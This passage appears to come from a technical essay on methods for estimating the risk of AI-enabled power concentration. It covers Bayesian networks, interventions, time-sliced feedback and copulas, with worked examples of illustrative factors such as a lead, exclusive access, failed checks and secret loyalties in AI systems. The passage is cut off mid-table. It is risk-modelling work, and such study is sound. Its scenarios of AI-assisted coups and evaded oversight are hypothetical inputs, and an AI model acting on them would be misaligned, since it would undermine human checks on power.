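In this network, the probability that checks fail cannot exceed 50%, however many other factors have occurred, because those factors change it only by being evidence of F. If forecasters observe F, learning about L or X does not change their probability of C. If a forecaster already knows that automation was rapid but would still become more worried about checks on hearing of a lead, their beliefs require an arrow that this network does not have.

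Reasoning backward from an effect to its cause can depend heavily on one small probability in a table. In Henrion's example, the weather had made cold stress in the region 95% likely, but there were no reports of it. The expert estimated the chance of no reports at 2.5% if the stress was real and 95% if it was not. The lack of reports therefore lowered the probability of cold stress to 33%. If the 2.5% had been 10%, it would have been 67%. Henrion notes that this sensitivity arises when two pieces of evidence conflict.

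The three-factor example has the same weakness, though it is less fragile. If the chance of a large lead without rapid automation were 5% instead of 10%, observing one would raise the probability of F to 77% rather than 62.5%. Forecasters of AI-enabled power concentration are likely to spend most of their effort on worlds with rapid automation, but how much a lead should change their estimate of F depends just as much on how often one would arise without rapid automation.

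### Explaining away

Two effects of a common cause are related until we learn whether the cause occurred, whereas two causes of a common effect can be independent at first and become related once we observe the effect.

Suppose an AI company shuts most of its researchers out of its best models. Automation may have made the researchers redundant, or a theft may have prompted stricter security. Suppose also that each cause has a 20% probability, the two are independent, and the lockout happens if at least one of them does. The probability of a lockout is then 36%, and observing one raises the probability of automation to 20% / 36%, or about 56%. If we then learn that there was a theft, the probability of automation drops back to 20%, because the theft fully accounts for the lockout. This pattern is called explaining away, and *Intercausal Reasoning with Uninstantiated Ancestor Nodes* (Druzdzel,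 2013) describes it as the most common form of reasoning from one cause to another.

Most people can reason this way without training. Henrion and Druzdzel asked people to think aloud about Harry, who starts sneezing in a new acquaintance's house and might have either a cold or an allergy to a cat. Most of them saw that finding paw prints made a cold less likely, and that hearing a small dog bark made it more likely again, since the dog could have left the prints. In the network built for this story, sneezing raises the probability of a cold from 8% to 52%. The paw prints reduce it to a little over a quarter, and the barking brings it back up to 44%.

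Henrion and Druzdzel also prove when the pattern holds. If two causes, A and B, are independent beforehand, observing their effect E makes them negatively related exactly when

P(E | both) × P(E | neither) < P(E | only A) × P(E | only B)

If the inequality is reversed, observing the effect makes the causes positively related. This can happen when the effect usually needs both causes. Suppose that two independent preconditions each have a 20% probability, and that a coup attempt has a 90% chance if both hold and a 10% chance otherwise. News of an attempt raises the probability of each precondition to 39%. Confirming one of them then raises the probability of the other to 69%.

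This can mislead anyone who works backward from an imagined disaster. If someone assumes a coup has happened and asks whether it came through a company's leaders or through the head of state, evidence for one route makes the other seem less likely, even if the two were independent beforehand. Within one route, each step seems to make the others more likely. Neither impression reliably shows how the factors are related before anyone knows whether a coup will happen.

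### Keeping the tables small

The common-cause network needs seven probabilities, one for F and two for each factor. A full tree for the same four variables would need 15. With ten factors and one common cause, the network needs 21 and the full tree needs 2,047.

This saving disappears if a node has many parents. A yes-or-no variable with k yes-or-no parents needs a table with 2ᵏ rows, which means 1,024 rows for ten parents. The table grows even faster when the variables have more states. By the general formula in *Surjective Independence of Causal Influences for Local Bayesian Network Structures* (Drury, Barons and Smith, 2025), a three-state variable with five three-state parents needs 3⁵ × 2 = 486 probabilities. Drury, Barons and Smith warn that experts asked for so many probabilities tire and become more prone to bias.

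A common shortcut is the noisy-OR model. It assumes that each cause, when present, has some chance of producing the effect by itself, and that the causes neither help nor hinder one another. This chance is the cause's causal strength, qᵢ. A leak, q₀, covers everything the diagram leaves out. The effect fails to occur only if the leak and every cause present all fail to produce it:

P(effect | causes present) = 1 − (1 − q₀) × ∏(1 − qᵢ)

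The product runs over the causes that are present. With k causes, the model needs k + 1 numbers instead of 2ᵏ, so ten causes need 11.

A causal strength differs from a conditional probability. In the three-factor example, exclusive access has a 10% probability without rapid automation and a 50% probability with it. The leak is therefore 0.1, and it alone would produce exclusive access in 10% of the worlds with rapid automation. Automation must account for another 40 percentage points out of the remaining 90, so its causal strength is 40/90, or about 0.44. The formula then gives 1 − 0.9 × 0.556 = 0.5, the correct conditional probability. Entering 0.5 as the causal strength would give 55% instead and raise the marginal probability of exclusive access from 20% to 21.25%.

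Most experts would find it easier to give the 50% than the 0.44, because the 50% is simply the probability of exclusive access in worlds with rapid automation and no other listed cause. Henrion rewrites the formula to use that probability directly, dividing each cause's (1 − pᵢ) by (1 − p₀), where pᵢ is the assessed probability and p₀ is the leak. If strict security rules on their own also gave exclusive access a 50% probability, the probability with both causes present would be 1 − 0.9 × (0.5/0.9)², or about 72%.

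The noisy-OR shortcut worked well for apple trees. Late pruning, late fertilising and a warm autumn can each cause a tree to keep growing too late in the season. Henrion's expert had assessed all eight combinations of these causes, and a noisy-OR with four numbers gave almost the same table. For loss of fine root hairs, an extended version replaced 18 probabilities with five, and no result differed from the expert's by more than 0.15.

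Causes of AI-enabled power concentration are less likely to act separately. In the scenario tree from the previous section, the probability that checks fail is about 11% with neither a large lead nor exclusive access, 30% with one of them, and 60% with both. A noisy-OR model fitted to the 11% and the 30% gives only 45% for both. Using this shortcut would lower the probability of all three factors occurring together from 6% to about 4.5%.

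Drury and colleagues consider the assumption that causes act separately too strong for most real systems. They propose sorting causes into groups, so that causes can interact within a group while the groups still act separately. A lead and exclusive access could form one group, with a full table of four rows. A noisy-OR could then combine that group with unrelated reasons for checks to fail, such as an underfunded regulator. Experts would have to say which causes interact, but that is probably easier than giving a probability for every combination.

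### Observing and intervening

Every probability in this section so far has concerned what to believe after learning something. Policymakers usually want to know what will happen if they change something, and that probability can be very different.

Pearl (2013), in *A Probabilistic Calculus of Actions*, uses a barometer to show how observing a variable differs from setting it. A falling barometer is evidence that a storm is coming, but forcing the needle down by hand doesn't change the chance of a storm. Pearl writes P(y | x) for the probability of y after observing x, and P(y | do(x)) for its probability after someone sets x from outside. To calculate the effect of an intervention, we delete the table that determines x, fix x at its new value, and leave every other table unchanged. This removes the arrows into x, so the intervention can affect only variables downstream of x.

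In the common-cause network, observing a large lead raises the probability of exclusive access from 20% to 35%. If a government instead creates the lead by merging the country's AI projects, and would do so whatever the pace of automation, the lead is no longer evidence of F and the probability of exclusive access stays at 20%. The probability that X and C both occur is 16% after observing a lead but 7% after imposing one. Imposing a lead is still dangerous because it guarantees one of the three factors, which raises the probability of all three from 3.2% to 7%.

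An ordinary conditional probability can make a helpful policy look harmful. Suppose a law requiring outside audits would halve the probability that checks fail, from 50% to 25% with rapid automation and from 10% to 5% without it. Suppose also that, because rapid automation alarms legislators, the probability that they pass the law is 60% if it happens and 10% if it doesn't.

| | With the law | Without the law |
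|---|---|---|
| Checks fail, if forecasters observe whether the law passes | 18.3% | 15.2% |
| Checks fail, if someone imposes or blocks the law regardless of F | 10% | 20% |

Forecasters who answered the conditional questions perfectly would report that checks are more likely to fail with the law than without it, because the law mostly passes in dangerous worlds. Anyone who mistook this difference for the law's effect would oppose a measure that halves the chance of failure.

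Even knowing the joint distribution exactly would not settle such questions. In *Causal inference in statistics*, Pearl (2009) stresses that a distribution does not determine how it would change under new conditions, so every causal conclusion needs a causal assumption. The tree from the previous section shows how much the choice of assumption can matter. One way to draw that tree as a network is with arrows from L to X and from both L and X to C. Under this assumption, imposing a large lead gives X and C a joint probability of 50% × 60% = 30%.

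But a hidden common cause, with no arrows between the factors, can give exactly the same eight leaf probabilities. The cause must have a probability of about 18.4%. L and X must each have a probability of 71.6% when the cause is present and 8.4% when it is absent, and the corresponding probabilities for C must be 63.0% and 10.3%. In this network, imposing a lead leaves the probability of X and C together at 9%. Two forecasters could therefore agree on every marginal, conditional and joint probability for L, X and C, but disagree by a factor of more than three about the effect of merging a country's AI projects.

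For a variable with no parents, such as F, setting its value changes the other probabilities in the same way as observing that value. Preventing rapid automation would reduce the probability that all three factors occur from 3.2% to 0.1%, just as learning that it will not happen would. Halving the probability of rapid automation to 12.5% would reduce the joint probability to 1.65%. These figures assume that F shares no causes with the other factors. If, for example, competition between companies drives both automation and attempts to evade oversight, slowing automation would reduce the risk by less than calculated here.

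Real policies also do more than set a single variable. A government that merged its AI projects would probably restrict access to the result at the same time, which would change the table for X as well as the value of L. A network can include this second effect, but only if its builder anticipates it.

### Feedback and time slices

Davidson and colleagues argue that exclusive access (X) and secret loyalties (S) each make the other easier to bring about. A Bayesian network cannot represent this loop with arrows in both directions between X and S, because the product of the conditional probability tables would no longer be a probability distribution.

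For example, suppose X and S each have a probability of 50% if the other is present and 10% if it is absent. Multiplying P(X | S) by P(S | X), and doing the same for the other three combinations, gives 25% for both, 5% for each one alone and 81% for neither. The four results add up to 116%.

Biologists have the same difficulty with genes, which often regulate one another in loops, and *Gene regulatory network inference* (2018) describes the ban on loops as one of the main limitations of Bayesian networks in that field. The usual remedy is a dynamic Bayesian network, which gives each variable a separate node for each period, so that exclusive access this year affects secret loyalties next year, and vice versa. *Causal diagramming for assessing human system risk in spaceflight* argues that this is more accurate anyway, because real-world feedback always takes some time. *Identifiability and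 Transportability in Dynamic Causal Networks* (2016) calls the variables for one period a slice. Arrows may run from one slice to the next, and also within a slice if they form no loop there.

Suppose, for illustration, that neither X nor S is present at the start and that each is permanent once it appears. Each has a 5% chance of appearing in any year if the other was absent the year before, and a 20% chance if the other was present.

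| After five years | Without feedback (always 5%) | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusive access | 22.6% | 27.6% |
| Both | 5.1% | 15.0% |
| At least one | 40.1% | 40.1% |

Feedback nearly triples the probability that exclusive access and secret loyalties both occur. It also raises the marginal probability of each, but multiplying the new marginals would still give only 7.6%. The probability that at least one occurs does not change, because feedback starts only after one factor has appeared. Feedback therefore matters a great deal if power concentration requires both factors, but makes no difference in this model if either is enough.

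The remedy requires more judgments and computing time. Without the simplifying assumption of permanence, X and S each need a table with four rows, because each depends on the previous state of both. The same eight numbers can be used every year if nothing else changes, but there is little reason to expect that given AI progress, and separate tables for five years would need 40 numbers. With five variables that all affect one another, each step needs 5 × 2⁵ = 160 numbers.

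Calculation also gets harder with more slices. In an example in *Tractable Inference for Complex Stochastic Processes* (2013), variables that start out independent are all correlated by the third slice, although the diagram has few arrows. Exact updating then requires tracking every combination of states (*Exploiting Causality for Selective Belief Filtering in Dynamic Bayesian Networks*, 2014), and 20 yes-or-no variables have more than a million combinations. A model small enough for forecasters to fill in by hand should stay well below that size, so a lack of good judgments will usually limit it before computation does.

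The length of a step also matters, because feedback in the yearly model has no effect until the second year. If AI systems could help a leader extend exclusive access within weeks, yearly steps would miss most of the danger. Monthly steps would capture more of it, but they would require 60 slices for the same five years and estimates of monthly probabilities, which few people have any intuition for.

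Forecasters who only want the probability of both factors after five years don't need time slices, because a single arrow between X and S, in either direction, can reproduce all the figures in the right-hand column of the table. But a single-arrow network would give the wrong answer about policy. Suppose a rule prevented exclusive access for the whole five years. The probability of secret loyalties would then be 22.6% in the yearly model. A single arrow from X to S gives 17.3%, which exaggerates the rule's benefit, and one from S to X gives 27.6%, which implies no benefit.

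## Copulas: joining separate distributions without naming a cause

Some drivers of AI-enabled power concentration are quantities, such as how far ahead the leading project is and how fast capabilities grow. A copula can model how these quantities depend on each other without the bins that a scenario tree needs. The forecaster gives a full probability distribution for each quantity and then separately chooses the copula, which is the function that joins the distributions.

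Touzet and colleagues note that a copula, unlike a Bayesian network, represents statistical dependence without assuming what causes what. A forecaster who expects large leads and fast growth to go together doesn't have to decide whether fast growth widens leads, large leads speed up growth, or automated research causes both. But a copula, like any joint distribution, cannot by itself predict the effects of a policy.

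The examples in this section use two invented distributions. The lead over the nearest rival is exponential, with a median of about 5 months and a 20% chance of exceeding 12 months. The pace of capability growth, measured as a multiple of the recent pace, is lognormal (its logarithm follows a normal curve), with a median of 2 and a 20% chance of exceeding 4. Defining a "large lead" as more than 12 months gives L the same 20% probability as in the three-factor example.

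### Sklar's theorem

The mathematician Abe Sklar showed in 1959 that any joint distribution of two quantities can be written as

F(x, y) = C(F₁(x), F₂(y))

F₁ and F₂ are the marginal distributions. F₁(x) is the probability that the lead is at most x months, so F₁(12) = 0.8. F₂(y) is the probability that the pace is at most y, so F₂(4) = 0.8. F(x, y) is the probability that the lead is at most x and the pace is at most y in the same world. The copula C takes two percentiles and gives the probability that both quantities are at or below them.

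Percentiles put every quantity on the same scale. If we replace each possible lead with its percentile, the result is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, whatever the original distribution. A copula is a joint distribution for quantities that are each uniformly distributed in this way. Bücher and Klein (2026) explain in *Copulas for Geostatistical Data* that the marginals contain no information about dependence, so the copula, C, must contain all of it.

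The theorem also works in reverse, which is how modellers use it. Any copula combined with any marginals gives a valid joint distribution. The probability that the lead exceeds 12 months and the pace exceeds 4 is then

P(both exceed) = 1 − 0.8 − 0.8 + C(0.8, 0.8)

Under independence, C(u, v) = u × v, which gives the familiar 4%. The Fréchet bounds are copulas too. The upper bound, the smaller of u and v, describes two quantities that always rise together. The lower bound, the larger of u + v − 1 and 0, describes two quantities that always move in opposite directions. With three quantities, the lower bound is no longer a copula because, as *Coping with Copulas* (Schmidt, 2006) explains, two quantities that each move exactly opposite to a third must move together.

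Schmidt also illustrates the separation of marginals from dependence with a pair of dice. Renumbering the faces 11 to 16 changes the joint distribution but not the way one throw relates to the other. Similarly, measuring the lead in days or on a logarithmic scale leaves the copula unchanged. A forecaster who comes to expect longer leads can change F₁ and keep C, whereas in a scenario tree they would have to revise several branches.

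### Sampling from a Gaussian copula

The most common choice of C comes from the bivariate normal distribution, the bell curve for two variables. It has one parameter, ρ, which is the correlation between two standard normal variables (with mean 0 and standard deviation 1). If Φ is the cumulative distribution of one such variable and Φ_ρ is the joint distribution of the two, the Gaussian copula is

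C(u, v) = Φ_ρ(Φ⁻¹(u), Φ⁻¹(v))

This has no simple closed form, but sampling from it is easy:

1. Draw two independent standard normal numbers, Z₁ and Z₂. Set X₁ = Z₁ and X₂ = ρZ₁ + √(1 − ρ²) × Z₂, which gives them a correlation of ρ.
2. Convert each to a percentile: U₁ = Φ(X₁) and U₂ = Φ(X₂).
3. Look up each percentile in its own marginal: lead = F₁⁻¹(U₁) and pace = F₂⁻¹(U₂).

Suppose ρ is 0.5 and the first step draws 1.2 and 0.3. Then X₁ is 1.2 and X₂ is 0.5 × 1.2 + 0.866 × 0.3 = 0.86, which are at the 88.5th and 80.5th percentiles. In the two marginals, these percentiles are a lead of 16 months and a pace of 4.1 times the recent one, so this simulated world has both a large lead and fast growth. Over many draws, about 8.7% of worlds have both, compared with 4% under independence.

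With more than two quantities, the first step uses a matrix of correlations, and the other two steps stay the same. *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (2025) applies this procedure to processes in which AI takes over some of the stages. Each stage has one marginal with AI and another without it. If AI also changes how the stages depend on one another, the analyst adjusts the correlation matrix. Adding up the simulated outcomes gives the probability that the total exceeds any chosen amount.

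### Pearson, Spearman and Kendall correlation

The ρ in a Gaussian copula is the correlation between two hidden normal variables. It usually differs from the correlation between the lead and the pace, and confusing the two can cause large errors.

The ordinary (Pearson) correlation coefficient measures how close two quantities come to a straight-line relationship, and it depends on the marginals as well as the copula. If two quantities are lognormal and their logarithms have a standard deviation of 1, a Gaussian copula with ρ = 0.5 gives them a Pearson correlation of only 0.38. If the standard deviation is 2, the correlation is 0.12. Schmidt shows that some Pearson correlations are impossible for such skewed quantities. With a standard deviation of 2, the correlation cannot fall below −0.018, even if one quantity always falls when the other rises. A forecaster who saw a correlation near zero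 could easily conclude that the two were nearly unrelated.

Rank correlations avoid this problem because they depend only on the copula. Spearman's correlation, ρ_S, is the Pearson correlation between the two percentiles. Kendall's correlation, τ, compares two worlds drawn independently from the joint distribution. It is the probability that the world with the longer lead also has the faster growth, minus the probability that it has the slower growth.

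Ruppert (2011), in *Copulas*, gives formulas that connect both to the Gaussian parameter. Rearranged, they are

ρ = 2 sin(πρ_S / 6) and ρ = sin(πτ / 2)

Spearman's correlation is always within 0.02 of ρ, so analysts often treat the two as equal. Kendall's correlation is noticeably smaller. When ρ is 0.5, Spearman's is 0.48 and Kendall's is one third.

Kendall's τ is the easiest version to interpret. If someone thinks there is a two-thirds chance that, of two worlds, the one with the longer lead also has the faster growth, their τ is 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3, which implies a ρ of 0.5. A later section covers whether people can judge such probabilities reliably.

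### Dependence in the tails

Two copulas can have the same rank correlation and still differ greatly in how often extreme values coincide. The coefficient of upper tail dependence measures this:

λ_U = limit, as q approaches 1, of P(pace above its q-th percentile | lead above its q-th percentile)

The lower coefficient, λ_L, is the corresponding limit for very small values. For a copula C, it is the limit of C(q, q)/q as q approaches 0.

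For a Gaussian copula, both coefficients are zero unless ρ is exactly 1. With ρ at 0.5, when the lead is in its top 20%, the pace has a 44% chance of being in its own top 20%. That chance falls to 24% for the top 5% and 13% for the top 1%, and it approaches zero as the threshold rises further. All three figures are far above what independence would give, so the dependence still has an effect at the thresholds forecasters care about, even though the coefficients are zero.

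Student's t copula behaves differently because of an extra step in its sampling. It starts with the same correlated normals but divides both by one shared random number, √(ξ/ν). Here ξ is the sum of ν squared standard normals, and ν is called the degrees of freedom. When the shared number happens to be small, both results become extreme at once. The tail coefficient is the same at both ends:

λ = 2 × T(−√((ν + 1)(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ)))

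T is the cumulative distribution of Student's t with ν + 1 degrees of freedom. With ν = 4 and ρ = 0.5, the square root is 1.29, T gives 0.126, and λ is about 0.25. Even with ρ = 0, λ is about 0.08. The shared number doesn't affect the signs of the normals, so a t copula also makes opposite extremes more likely, such as a huge lead with very slow growth. As ν grows, the t copula approaches the Gaussian.

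The Clayton and Gumbel copulas each have tail dependence at one end only:

- Clayton: C(u, v) = (u^−θ + v^−θ − 1)^(−1/θ), with θ > 0
- Gumbel: C(u, v) = exp(−[(−ln u)^θ + (−ln v)^θ]^(1/θ)), with θ ≥ 1

For Clayton, C(q, q)/q simplifies to (2 − q^θ)^(−1/θ), which approaches 2^(−1/θ) as q approaches zero. *Design loads for wave impacts* (2025), which uses these families to predict extreme loads on maritime structures, gives τ = θ/(θ + 2) for Clayton and τ = 1 − 1/θ for Gumbel, where τ is Kendall's correlation. These formulas make it possible to compare the families at the same overall strength of dependence.

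| Family, with Kendall's τ at one third | Lower tail coefficient | Upper tail coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, ρ = 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Student t, ρ = 0.5, ν = 4 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Clayton, θ = 1 | 2^(−1/θ) = 0.50 | 0 |
| Gumbel, θ = 1.5 | 0 | 2 − 2^(1/θ) = 0.41 |

For a pair like lead and pace, the upper tail matters most. If ordinary leads depend mainly on funding and talent, while very long leads arise only when automated research takes off, the link with growth should be strongest at the top. A Gumbel copula is a natural choice in that case, and a Clayton copula with both scales reversed also concentrates dependence there. If governments or rivals react most strongly to the most extreme leads, the link might instead weaken at the top.

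With enough data, analysts can choose the copula family that fits best. Ruppert fits five families to flows in two pipelines, where one flow tends to fall as the other rises. The Gumbel copula fits badly because it cannot represent negative dependence, and the Frank copula, which has no tail dependence, fits somewhat better than the Gaussian and the t. Forecasters have no comparable record of leads and growth rates in advanced AI, so they have to choose a copula using arguments like those in the previous paragraph. Touzet and colleagues list the difficulty of choosing an appropriate copula as one of the method's main drawbacks.

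### Default correlation and the 2008 crisis

The best-known dispute over a copula comes from credit markets. In 2000 David Li published a model of default correlation that Ruppert calls "well-known but controversial". Li treated the time until each borrower defaults as exponentially distributed and joined these times with a Gaussian copula. Analysts could estimate each borrower's default risk separately and summarise the dependence with correlations, often a single one for a whole pool.

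Banks and rating agencies used models of this type for collateralised debt obligations, including many built from mortgage securities. Such an obligation divides the income from a pool of loans or bonds into layers. The junior layers absorb the first losses, and the senior layers lose money only if a large share of the pool defaults. The value of a senior layer therefore depends heavily on the probability that many borrowers default together.

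A simplified version of the model shows what can go wrong. Suppose a very large pool contains identical loans, each with a default probability of p. Each loan has a hidden score equal to √ρ × M + √(1 − ρ) × εᵢ, where M is a standard normal number that all the loans share, such as the state of the economy, and εᵢ is specific to the loan. A loan defaults if its score falls below Φ⁻¹(p). For a given M, the share of loans that default is

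Φ((Φ⁻¹(p) − √ρ × M) / √(1 − ρ))

Suppose a senior layer loses money only if more than a fifth of the loans default. With illustrative values of 5% for p and 0.1 for ρ, this has a probability of about 0.4%. Three different mistakes could each make that figure more than ten times too low:

| What was wrong | Corrected probability that the senior layer loses money |
|---|---|
| Default probability is really 10%, not 5% | 6.3% |
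| Correlation is really 0.3, not 0.1 | 4.3% |
| The copula is really a t with 4 degrees of freedom | 5.4% |

Critics of the formula point to the last row. In *Wired* in 2009, Felix Salmon called Li's model "a quick—and fatally flawed—way to assess risk", as Ruppert reports. *From Dependence to Causation* (2016) notes that a Gaussian copula is a poor choice for extreme events because it lacks tail dependence, which is one reason people blamed it for the crisis. Statisticians had warned about related mistakes before Li's paper. *Correlation and Dependence in Risk Management* (Embrechts, McNeil and Straumann, 1999) used counterexamples to show that several common beliefs about correlation fail outside the normal distribution and closely related distributions.

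Others put more blame on the inputs. Estimates of mortgage defaults relied heavily on years when American house prices were rising, so the default probabilities and the correlations were probably both too low for a nationwide fall in prices. With higher values for both, a Gaussian copula would have given much more alarming results. Traders also knew before the crisis that a single correlation did not fit the market, because they needed a different one to reproduce the price of each layer.

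The losses alone cannot settle the dispute, since errors in the formula and errors in the inputs can have effects of about the same size. A t copula would not have protected a bank that badly underestimated the default probabilities. But summarising dependence in one correlation makes it easy to overlook the reason for that dependence. The correlation does not show that the loans share an exposure to house prices, whereas an analyst drawing a Bayesian network would have had to decide whether to include house prices.

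### More than two drivers

A Gaussian copula for ten drivers needs 45 correlations, one for each pair. If forecasters guess them separately, the guesses may contradict one another. Suppose someone thinks the pace of growth has a correlation of 0.8 with both the lead and the concentration of access, but that the lead and the concentration of access have a correlation of only 0.2. No three quantities can have these correlations, because two quantities that both follow a third closely must also follow each other to some extent. Here, the correlation between the lead and the concentration of access must be at least 0.8² − (1 − 0.8²) = 0.28.

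Any correlation matrix must be positive semidefinite, which means that no weighted sum of the quantities has a negative variance. The guesses above fail this test. If every quantity is scaled to a variance of 1, the pace minus two thirds of the lead and minus two thirds of the concentration of access would have a variance of −0.07.

Ruppert describes a standard repair that splits the matrix into its eigenvalues and eigenvectors, replaces any negative eigenvalue with a small positive number, and rescales the result so that the diagonal entries are 1 again. This changes the guesses of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.2 to about 0.78, 0.78 and 0.21. The change is small here but can be much larger when many guesses conflict. A forecaster might prefer to see the contradiction and decide which guess to give up.

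Even with a valid matrix, every pair has the same kind of dependence. A basic Clayton or Gumbel copula is more restrictive, because one θ covers all the pairs. The ordinary t copula has a single ν for all of them, although Demarta and McNeil (2005), in *The t Copula and Related Copulas*, construct versions that allow more variety.

Vine copulas solve both problems by building the joint distribution from pairs. For three drivers, with the pace of growth as driver 1, the lead as driver 2 and the concentration of access as driver 3, one possible vine is

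c(u₁, u₂, u₃) = c₁₂(u₁, u₂) × c₁₃(u₁, u₃) × c₂₃|₁(u₂|₁, u₃|₁)

Each c is a copula density, which shows where the probability is concentrated. The first two terms join the pace to each of the other drivers. The last joins the lead and the concentration of access given the pace, using their percentiles among worlds with that pace. Each term can come from a different copula family, for example Gumbel for pace and lead and Gaussian for the other two.

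The pieces of a vine cannot contradict one another. If all three are Gaussian, the last term has its own correlation, r, between the lead and the concentration of access once we account for the pace. It can take any value from −1 to 1. The overall correlation between the two is then

0.8 × 0.8 + r × √((1 − 0.8²)(1 − 0.8²)) = 0.64 + 0.36r

This always lies between 0.28 and 1, so the impossible 0.2 never comes up.

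A full vine for ten drivers still has 45 pieces, but analysts can shorten it by assuming that the later ones show no dependence. If they drop the last term above, the lead and the concentration of access are related only through the pace of growth. This structure matches the common-cause network in the previous section, with a continuous variable in place of a yes-or-no one. Factor copulas, which Bücher and Klein also review, have a similar structure but treat the shared driver as hidden.

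People can also supply the conditional terms in a vine more easily than a consistent matrix. *Prior Elicitation for Generalised Linear Models and Extensions* (Hosack, 2023) builds a vine by asking experts for a median, then adding hypothetical results one at a time and asking how it would change.

### Yes-or-no events

Copulas are much less appealing for yes-or-no events, such as whether outside checks fail. If two events each have a 20% probability, and we code each as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't, each marginal distribution function takes only the values 0, 0.8 and 1. A copula's definition fixes its value whenever either input is 0 or 1, so only the choice of C(0.8, 0.8) affects the joint probability.

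Geenens (2023), in *(Re-)reading Sklar (1959)*, argues that the usual statement of Sklar's theorem obscures the fact that more than one copula can fit the same joint distribution when the variables are discrete, as events are. Sklar's original paper, in French, contains three separate theorems rather than one. One establishes a unique function, later called the subcopula, defined only on the values that the marginals take. Another shows that this function can be extended to a full copula, generally in more than one way. For continuous quantities, the subcopula is already the full copula. For events, Geenens regards the extension as arbitrary and concludes that copula methods for discrete variables "miss entirely their own point".

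The scenario tree gave a large lead and exclusive access a joint probability of 10%, which requires C(0.8, 0.8) to be 0.7. A Gumbel copula with a τ of 0.32, a Gaussian with a τ of 0.41 and a Clayton with a τ of 0.60 all have this value. All three assign the same probability to every combination of the two events, so the choice among them matters only if the forecaster later changes the marginals and keeps the copula. If the probability of each event fell to 5%, the joint probability would be 1.6% with the Gaussian and 2.1% with the Gumbel.

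For a pair of events, a copula reduces to one number. For a Gaussian copula, that number is the tetrachoric correlation, ρ. Suppose each event has a hidden normal score and happens only when that score is in the top 20%. Then ρ is the correlation between the two scores that gives the events the right joint probability. For L and X in the tree, it is 0.61. The Pearson correlation between the events, coded as 0 and 1, is only (10% − 4%)/16% = 0.375. Using 0.375 as the Gaussian parameter by mistake would lower the joint probability from 10% to 7.4%.

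The hidden score is easy to interpret for L, because a large lead means that a continuous quantity has passed a threshold. For the failure of outside checks, the score may be only a modeling convenience.

With three events, a Gaussian copula also sets the probability that all three occur, which the pairwise probabilities do not determine. In the tree, L and X have a joint probability of 10%, and each has a joint probability of 9% with C. The tetrachoric correlations are 0.61, 0.52 and 0.52, and a Gaussian copula with these values gives all three events a joint probability of 5.7%, close to the tree's 6%. But the pairwise probabilities alone would allow anything from 0 to 9%. If a forecaster thinks that checks fail in 90% of worlds with both a large lead and exclusive access, and never when only one of them is present, the joint probability of all three is 9%, with the same marginals and pairwise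 probabilities. The Gaussian copula would still give 5.7%, because it has no parameter for an effect that appears only when two factors coincide.

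## How much the assumed dependence changes tail probabilities

The table compares illustrative results from several versions of the three-factor example. Every version gives a large lead (L), exclusive access (X) and the failure of outside checks (C) a probability of 20% each, and the versions differ only in how the factors depend on one another. The Gaussian copula version gives every pair of hidden scores a correlation of 0.5.

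| Assumption | Two given factors | All three | At least two | At least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | 4% | 0.8% | 10.4% | 48.8% |
| Common-cause network | 7% | 3.2% | 14.6% | 42.2% |
| Gaussian copula, ρ = 0.5 | 8.7% | 5.0% | 16.1% | 38.9% |
| Scenario tree | 9–10% | 6% | 16% | 38% |
| Perfect dependence | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |

If power concentration requires all three factors, its estimated probability ranges from 0.8%, assuming independence, to 20%. If any one factor is enough, the order of the estimates reverses, and independence gives the highest.

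Switching from independence to the tree multiplies the probability that all three factors occur by 7.5, but lowers the probability that at least one occurs by only about a fifth. The second change is larger in percentage points (10.8 against 5.2), so dependence still matters to a forecaster who thinks any single factor would be enough.

The tools give different answers here because their inputs differ, as the column for two given factors shows. With the same joint distribution, they give the same answer. In the common-cause network, exclusive access has a 35% probability given a large lead, and checks have a 45.7% probability of failing given both. Entering those figures in a scenario tree gives 20% × 35% × 45.7% = 3.2%, the same as the network. A Gaussian copula with a correlation of 0.34, which gives each pair of factors the network's joint probability of 7%, also gives a probability of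 about 3.2% for all three. A copula matched to the tree's pairwise probabilities in the same way gives 5.7%, compared with the tree's 6%. Most of the spread between the middle rows therefore comes from differences in how strongly the factors are assumed to be linked.

### Calculating the Gaussian figure

The 5.0% comes from a single integral that can be checked by hand. When every pair of factors has the same correlation ρ, each factor's hidden score can be written like a loan's in the credit example, as √ρ × M + √(1 − ρ) × ε, with all three factors sharing M. A factor occurs if its score is in the top 20%, which means above 0.8416.

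Once M is known, the factors are independent, and each occurs with probability

p(m) = Φ((√ρ × m − 0.8416) / √(1 − ρ))

The probability that all three occur is then p(m)³, averaged over the possible values of M:

P(L and X and C) = ∫ φ(m) × p(m)³ dm

Here φ is the standard normal density. When ρ = 0.5, p(m) simplifies to Φ(m − 1.190). Summing the integrand at integer values of m already gives a good approximation.

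| m | φ(m) | p(m) | p(m)³ | φ(m) × p(m)³ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3989 | 11.7% | 0.0016 | 0.064% |
| 1 | 0.2420 | 42.5% | 0.0765 | 1.852% |
| 2 | 0.0540 | 79.1% | 0.4948 | 2.672% |
| 3 | 0.0044 | 96.5% | 0.8982 | 0.398% |
| 4 | 0.0001 | 99.8% | 0.9926 | 0.013% |

The total is 5.00%, or 5.01% with smaller steps. About 86% of it comes from the 16% of worlds where M is above 1. The common-cause network uses the same calculation, but its shared factor takes only two values, so the integral is a sum of two terms.

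Changing the power and the threshold adapts the integral to other cases. In *Quantitative Risk Management*, Embrechts, Frey and colleagues consider five daily investment losses with pairwise correlations of 0.5. Using simulation, they estimate a 0.00748% probability that all five exceed their 99th percentiles on the same day. The integral gives the same figure with a fifth power and a threshold of 2.326.

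### Rarer events and more factors

If each factor has a probability of 5% instead of 20%, the same correlation of 0.5 has a much larger relative effect. All three factors then occur together in 0.50% of worlds, about 40 times the 0.0125% expected under independence. At 20%, the ratio was about 6.

The conditional probabilities explain the difference. When each marginal probability is 20%, the probability of exclusive access under the copula is 44% given a large lead, and the probability of failed checks is 57% given both. Under independence, each would be 20%, so the copula's joint probability is higher by a factor of 2.2 × 2.9, or 6.3. When the marginals are 5%, the two conditional probabilities are 24% and 41%. Cutting the marginals by three quarters reduces the conditional probabilities by less than half, so assuming independence now understates the first by a factor of 4.9 and the second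 by a factor of 8.1.

Each additional factor adds another conditional probability that the independence assumption sets too low. The table shows how many times more likely all the factors are to occur together under a Gaussian copula with a correlation of 0.5 than under independence.

| Probability of each factor | Two factors | Three factors | Five factors |
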